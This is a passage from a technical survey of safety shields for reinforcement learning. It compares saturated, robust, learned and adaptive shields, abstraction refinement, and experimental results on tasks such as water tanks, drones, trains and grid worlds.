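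Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further agent. In the example, one saturated shield allows the failing action only in the left room and another only in the right. To approach such a shield, Heck and colleagues start with the safest actions and add observed choices one at a time. After each addition, they compute the highest risk an agent could cause and undo the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the additions.

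The shield can also learn while the agent is acting, as long as it changes its rules only between runs. If it changed them during a run, it could allow the failing action in the left room when a run goes left, and in the right room when a run goes right. Each set of rules would be safe by itself, but the shield would allow an agent that takes the failing action in both rooms.

The experiments used agents trained for reward without regard to safety. The threshold shield in this comparison limits the difference in risk, not the ratio. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

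| Task | Risk limit | Failure without shield | Safest actions only | Threshold shield | Shield that learns between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / about 100% | 0.047 / 84% |
| Drone, small map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / about 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Drone, large map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |
| Slippery corridor | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0.125 / 74% | 0.125 / 94% |

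The threshold shield did not reduce the risk in power management. On the large drone map, it stayed within the risk limit and allowed more actions than the learning shield, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The learning shield gains little with agents that rarely repeat themselves. When an agent acted at random on the small drone map, the learning shield allowed only the safest actions.

### Budgets and uncertain probabilities

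All these shields assume that the probabilities are exact. If the designer of the three-step example underestimates the failure probability as 0.07, three risky actions appear to carry a total risk of 1 − 0.93³ = 0.196. Even a shield that tracks the whole run then allows them, although the real risk is 0.271.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead gives each action a set of possible probabilities and lets an adversary choose the worst one. If the failure probability may be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12, the worst case for one risky action is 1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.226, so the shield blocks that action. This is safe, but it forbids an action that is acceptable at the true value of 0.1.

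The shield works on a finite abstraction. For each group of states, it stores an upper bound on the risk under the worst probabilities. It also keeps a violation budget, which is initially the total risk p that the designer accepts. In each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every group that might come next. Each budget must be at least that group's risk bound, and the expected budget under the worst probabilities must not exceed the current budget.

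In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to either room and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5, but it cannot assign 1 to both. The agent commits to an assignment before the coin toss, which gives the shield the information it lacked about the other room. The method can therefore allow every safe agent without contradicting the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, whose shields see only the agent's actions.

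The paper proves that every agent that obeys the shield violates the specification with probability at most p, provided that the true probabilities are in the given sets and the initial risk bound is at most p. This holds even if the original system has infinitely many states. A second theorem, on permissiveness, shows that if the risk bounds are exact, then for every safe strategy the shield allows one that earns at least as much reward. If the bounds are not exact, the paper gives a formula that bounds the loss.

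This second theorem also requires that a sequence of groups and actions determine the exact sequence of concrete states. The tank breaks this condition if opening the valve at level 5 can lead to 6 or 7 and both levels are in the same group. The shield is still safe on such an abstraction, but it may block more than necessary. The method also uses only the upper end of each risk interval, so a coarse abstraction can push the initial bound above p and leave the designer without a shield. The method has no refinement loop to correct this.

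The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The program estimated the sets of probabilities from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, with an overall confidence of 95 percent. Whenever the method could build a robust shield, the shield met the required safety level. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the method could not build one from the smallest samples because the sets were too wide. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities. A shield that used the single most likely value of each probability often got higher rewards with few samples but frequently missed the required safety level. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test runs, averaged over three training runs, so the evidence that the robust shields are safe comes mainly from the proof.

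## Refining the shield's model from the learner's experience

An agent that learns behind a shield produces data at every step, including the states it visits, the outcomes of its actions and the actions the shield blocks. A refinement loop can use these data to choose which group of states to split next, while proving every verdict from a model the designer trusts. If nobody has written such a model, a program can build one from the data and compute the shield from it.

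Choosing splits from data doesn't weaken the guarantee. The proof that the controller can stay in the proven winning set works for any grouping, so bad data can only waste time. A shield built from a learned model, however, can be unsafe if the model is wrong. Suppose opening the valve can raise the level of the nine-level tank by 1 or 2, but the learner has seen only rises of 1. Opening the valve at level 8 is then safe in the learned model but can cause an overflow in the real tank.

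If the rise is random, more data make such a gap less likely. When a rise of 2 has probability at least 0.01, the chance of missing it in 459 independent trials is below 1 percent, so the guarantee is statistical. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee of this kind for systems whose probabilities are estimated from samples. If an opponent picks the rise, no number of trials is enough, and the guarantee holds only if the data already contain every possible outcome.

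### Letting data choose the next split

The three-valued algorithm often has several undetermined groups it could split, and Neis's version does not specify which to choose. Choosing by the learner's visit counts alone can fail. In the example of the car driving towards a wall, speeds 0 and 1 form one group, and speeds 2 and 3 each form their own. A shield that allows only moves into proven winning states keeps the car at speeds 0 and 1, so the learner never visits the two undetermined groups and their counts stay at zero.

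Counting blocked actions works better. Whenever the learner tries to speed up from 1 to 2, the shield blocks the action because it leads into the speed-2 group, and the loop adds one to that group's score. The car cannot jump from speed 1 to speed 3, so at first only the speed-2 group's score rises. The loop therefore splits that group first, which saves a split. Once the nine winning states with speed 2 are proven winning, the car can reach them and the learner starts trying speed 3, so the speed-3 group's score rises. The loop should ignore actions that could lead to a proven losing state, since no split can make those actions safe.

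The loop can also weight each blocked action by the reward lost by blocking it. Many learners estimate the value of every action, so the lost reward is the estimated value of the blocked action minus that of the best allowed one. An action blocked 500 times at a loss of 0.01 each time scores 5, and one blocked 20 times at a loss of 1 each time scores 20. These estimates can be inaccurate because the learner may never have executed the blocked action. An inaccurate estimate can send the loop to a less useful group but cannot change a verdict.

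Data also provide a reason to stop refining. In the game where b decides whether x rises or falls, no play from the initial state reaches the states with b = 1, so the loop can skip them instead of splitting them forever.

No published shield appears to rank the groups of a safety game in this way, but parts of the idea exist. The learning shield of Heck and colleagues loosens its rules according to recorded choices but computes the risk from a known model. It can need a very large log of choices because each permission applies to only one history. They therefore also build a memoryless version, which ignores the history and can generalise from a smaller log.

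Reinforcement learners that refine their own abstractions rank the possible splits by how much they should help earn reward, not by whether they help prove safety. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) scores each pair of an abstract state and an abstract action by how heterogeneous it is, and splits the highest-scoring pairs. It either halves the range of each variable or clusters the concrete states that the agent visited. In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026), splitting begins near the goal and spreads outwards as information about rewards does. One maze with 1,024 states ended with 232 groups. A safety loop works outwards from the bad states, so it would often split different groups.

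### Training a controller inside the loop

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applies refinement to training a neural network that controls a system with known, deterministic equations of motion. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, as the abstract controller does in the games of Henzinger and colleagues.

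After some training, the program turns the network into a finite graph. For each grid box, it takes the network's action, computes a box that encloses all possible next states, and draws an edge to every grid box that this enclosure overlaps. A model checker then tests the graph against the required properties. If one fails, the program splits the boxes where it fails and resumes training on the finer grid. It halves a box only along the variables that the property mentions, because halving along all n variables would split each box into 2ⁿ.

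In one task, a car has to reach a hilltop at position 0.45. If the car might not get there from the box with positions 0 to 0.2 and speeds 0 to 0.02, the program splits the box at position 0.1 and leaves the speed range whole.

Jin and colleagues do not check whether a counterexample is spurious, because the abstraction does not identify the exact initial state it came from. A failure can mean that a box is too large, that the enclosure is too wide or that the network picked a bad action. Splitting and retraining may help in all these cases, but they add rounds. Retraining can also change the network's choices in boxes that passed earlier, so each round has to check the whole graph again. A successful run produces a single verified controller, which, unlike a shield, offers no choice of actions. A failed run does not prove that no safe controller exists.

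The experiments covered six control tasks and 16 combinations of network and property. All 16 networks trained in the loop passed verification and violated no property in simulation. For conventionally trained networks, Jin and colleagues used the verification tool Verisig 2.0, which proved the property in 8 of the 16 cases, was inconclusive in 2 and did not support the properties in the other 6. In three cases the conventional networks violated their property in simulation.

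Rewards were almost the same for both kinds of training. The loop-trained networks scored slightly lower on only one benchmark, B2 (−29 and −27 against −26 and −24). There, the conventional networks sometimes missed the region they had to reach, and the reward evidently did not penalise this enough.

Verification time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the verifier only needs the network's output for each box. On the hilltop task, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised the time from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. The number of boxes limits the method more. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, each check took 3,266 seconds, and Jin and colleagues consider plain boxes suitable only for systems with few variables. The loop may also use more experience than necessary, since the rival method in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which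 also verifies during training, needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks.

### Learning a probabilistic model from traces

Trainify needs the equations of motion. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, start without any model of the system. Their first model has one state, to which every action returns, so the first shield allows everything. The method then repeats three steps:

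1. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes behind the current shield, and the program records every episode as a trace.
2. The program removes everything irrelevant to safety from the traces and learns a Markov decision process from all traces collected so far.
3. It computes a new shield from the learned model.

A designer has to decide what is relevant to safety. In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles and pits. The program keeps only the terrain of the current tile and the directions of any adjacent pits, and drops the coordinates.

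The learning algorithm first joins the traces into a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no difference between the events recorded after them, and turns the counts on the edges into probabilities. Refinement begins with a few groups and splits them, while this algorithm begins with one node per recorded history and merges nodes. Its model can still become finer with more data, because the test can then detect smaller differences and may separate nodes that shared a state in the previous round.

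The shield then limits risk relative to the safest action, as in the work of Jansen and colleagues. It blocks an action if that action's probability of avoiding pits for two steps is less than 95 percent of the safest action's.

Tappler and colleagues compared shielded agents with the same learner without a shield on three layouts in eight sizes each, with 30 runs of 30,000 episodes per grid. In the zigzag layout, where the direct route passes slippery tiles beside the pits, the shield made almost no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably by the end of training. Violations fell as reward improved. The shielded runs also varied more, and on the largest zigzag grid some still had many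 violations at the end.

In a second layout, the agents easily found safe paths without the shield, and adding it changed neither reward nor violations. In the third, which has walls to walk around, the shield helped on the five larger grids, where the learned model had fewer states than the grid. On the three smaller grids the model had more states than the grid, because dropping the coordinates makes different tiles look alike and the algorithm needs extra states to distinguish their histories. Learning a shield therefore seems worthwhile when the rules that determine what is dangerous are much simpler than the whole environment.

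### Learning a game from a black box

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), Waga, Castellano and colleagues learn a safety game instead of a probabilistic model. They assume that the program can observe the environment's moves and that the two players' moves together determine the outcome. In their version of the water tank, the environment's move is the amount of water that flows in and out during a step.

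The program again joins the recorded runs into a tree and merges nodes unless a recorded outcome contradicts the merger. It solves the resulting game, replaces the shield, and repeats this regularly during training. Merging allows the shield to block an action before the agent has tried it. If the agent has crashed after turning left at one of two merged nodes, the shield blocks a left turn at both.

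Early in training, the data contain little evidence against merging any two nodes, so the standard algorithm merges too many and the shield blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the data contain the same sequence of moves and outcomes from both, and that sequence exceeds a threshold length. The threshold is high while episodes are short, as when the agent keeps crashing, and falls as episodes get longer.

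On all seven tasks tested, dynamic shielding had fewer training episodes with undesired events than unshielded learning or safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model without merging observations and keeps the agent away from places near danger. In a racing game, it reduced such episodes by about 77 percent compared with no shield and 70 percent compared with safe padding. On a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot, the reduction was only from 6,996 to 5,623.

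The table shows the quality of the best controller from each training run, averaged over 30 runs. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the share of test episodes without an undesired event.

| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 918.89 / 100% | 919.81 / 100% | 921.81 / 100% |
| Grid with second robot | 0.37 / 80% | 0.46 / 85% | 0.07 / 73% |
| Cliff walk | −69.13 / 100% | −66.00 / 100% | −65.93 / 100% |
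| Taxi | −147.61 / 57% | −139.62 / 67% | −92.93 / 100% |
| Self-driving car | 28.83 / 100% | 28.86 / 100% | 29.81 / 100% |
| Sidewalk robot | 0.93 / 93% | 0.90 / 89% | 0.67 / 89% |
| Car racing | 375.53 / 100% | 509.25 / 100% | 622.07 / 100% |

The shield helped most on the taxi and racing tasks. On the shared grid and the sidewalk it lowered the reward, probably because false mergers blocked useful exploration. Rebuilding the shield lengthened a training run by up to two and a half hours. Waga and colleagues kept only the randomness in the tasks that the program could observe as a move of the environment, so the results do not carry over directly to noisy systems.

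### Known structure, unknown numbers

Designers often know how a system works but not all of its transition probabilities. In an earlier method by Pranger and colleagues (2021), as described by Tappler and colleagues, the designer supplies the possible transitions, and the program estimates their probabilities from observed behaviour and computes new shields at regular intervals. Which states have risk 0 depends only on which transitions are possible, so if the designer's list is complete, the data can affect only how the shield treats small risks.

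Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do all the proving before deployment and leave only the numbers for later. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train responds with θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield stores a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If full braking has strength B, these bounds guarantee a braking rate of

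b = θ_low · B − φ_high,

and a train with speed v can stop within v²/(2b). The shield allows a command only if this distance will still be available at the end of the next control period. Otherwise it uses a backup controller that brakes fully.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With θ_low = 0.5 and φ_high = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate b is 0.4 metres per second squared and the stopping distance is 500 metres. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the stopping distance falls to 235 metres, and the shield lets the train keep its speed for much longer. The original proof still applies because it treats the bounds as variables and covers all values that give b > 0. Designers must also prove that better bounds never make the shield reclassify a state from safe to unsafe. Here this holds because better bounds can only raise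 b.

The bounds come from noisy measurements, so any of them could be wrong. If the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, adding 4.75σ to the measured value gives an upper bound that fails with probability one in a million. Averaging 100 independent measurements of the same quantity makes the margin ten times smaller.

The designer sets a total probability of failure, the safety budget, and each new bound uses up part of it. A budget of one in a million allows 100 bounds that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁸. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its last bounds and the agent continues under them.

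A learning agent can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must not see their values first. If it could compute ten upper bounds, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and keep the most convenient one, that bound would be wrong 40 percent of the time. The program also uses each measurement in only one control period. The train's next state depends on earlier measurements, so a later decision about the same measurement could indirectly depend on its value.

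Feng and colleagues prove that an entire run of any length is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget, provided that the equations have the right form, the noise has the stated distribution and the initial bounds are correct. An engineer can examine these conditions one at a time. Someone also has to find the formula for the safe states, which refinement would otherwise have to discover.

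### Actions that nobody has tried

A model learned from traces has no entry for an action that the agent has never taken in a given state. If the shield blocks all such actions, the agent cannot explore. Waga and colleagues treat untried actions as safe. Tappler and colleagues also treat them as safe during training, by assuming that they leave the state unchanged, but count them as violations in the final shield, when exploration is over.

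Under an optimistic rule, the agent usually has to cause harm before the shield can prevent it. For this reason, Tappler and colleagues accept that their method cannot enforce absolute safety. Unshielded learning has the same problem, and a shield built from a prior model avoids it only if that model is right. Carr and colleagues note that their shielded agents may violate the specification if the real system has transitions that the model lacks.

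Merging reduces the number of violations, since one crash can teach the shield to block several actions. The shield can also learn from milder events. In the racing game, a safety failure means the car leaves the road and spins without end. Waga and colleagues built the shield to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps, which is harmless in itself but often comes before a spin. In the taxi task, the shield learned to avoid hitting walls, which only sometimes breaks the taxi. This works if a milder event comes before the serious one and someone knows which event that is.

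Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with bounds wide enough to contain the true values. Their agent starts with too little freedom and gains more, unlike the agents of Waga and Tappler, which start with too much and lose some.

### Evidence that the shield hides

If a learned shield wrongly allows an action, the agent eventually takes it and the violation appears in the data, but a wrongly blocked action produces no data. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of failing but fails in one of its first two trials. The estimated risk is then 50 percent, so the shield blocks the action, and the estimate may stay there for the rest of training.

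Waga and colleagues address this problem in their safety proof. Their shield is safe if the learned game contains every behaviour of the real system. The learning algorithm finds such a game if the traces include a certain set of examples, but the shield may permanently keep some of these out of the data. They argue that the examples using only allowed actions are enough, and that the agent eventually collects these if it keeps trying all allowed actions in long enough episodes. This shows that the shield is safe in the limit, but not that safe actions blocked by mistake ever become available again.

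The agent could test blocked actions from time to time, but every test risks the harm that the shield exists to prevent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a shielding method for fixed datasets to data that arrive during training, and treats exploration both within and beyond the allowed actions as part of the problem.

Data from allowed actions can sometimes replace such tests. Feng and colleagues' train estimates θ by comparing its response to different commands. Because one formula covers all commands, gentle braking provides information about hard braking that the shield has not yet relied on. Tappler's learned model has a separate entry for each action in each state, so trials of one action reveal little about another. When the designer trusts the model and uses data only to choose splits, blocked actions don't need to be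 tested, because the program can compute their consequences from the model.

Shielded data can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose the tank's level rises by 1 or 2 with equal probability, and levels 5 to 9 form one group. If a shield has kept the level between 5 and 7, opening the valve in this group has never caused an overflow, so the estimated risk is 0. A new shield based on this estimate would allow "open" throughout the group. The agent would then reach level 8, where "open" overflows half the time, and level 9, where it always does. If the agent had visited all five levels equally often, the estimate would have been 30 percent. That figure is wrong for every individual level, so more data cannot correct the estimate until the group is split. The statistical test in Tappler and colleagues' method can find such a split, but only after the agent has visited the dangerous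 levels.

### When the system changes

A learned model can also become outdated. Tappler and colleagues' program learns from all traces since the start of training, which makes sense if the system stays the same. Suppose a floor is dry for 20,000 episodes and then becomes wet, so that an action that never failed now fails half the time. If the action is tried equally often in every episode, its estimated risk after another 1,000 episodes is only about 2.4 percent. Dropping old traces would correct the estimate faster but leave less data for every other estimate.

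Feng and colleagues handle changes between episodes by resetting the bounds and the budget at the start of each one. The agent can see the current bounds and the remaining budget, so it can learn a strategy for gathering information that works across a family of environments. The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of episodes.

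Their second train example shows how a shield can loosen old bounds during a run. The slope of the track changes by at most a known amount k per metre, so a bound on the slope's effect measured 50 metres back is still valid after adding 50k. As the train moves, the shield loosens its stored bound at a rate of k times the speed, until a new measurement improves it. The same method would cover a quantity that drifts over time, such as brake wear, if the designer knows how fast it can drift.

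In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction*, a learner that began a new task with the groups from an old one converged faster than the alternatives in every scenario where such reuse was possible. A shield can also keep all its proven verdicts when only the reward changes, because they depend on how the system moves and not on the reward. If the system changes, the old groups are still a reasonable starting point, but the program has to prove every verdict again.
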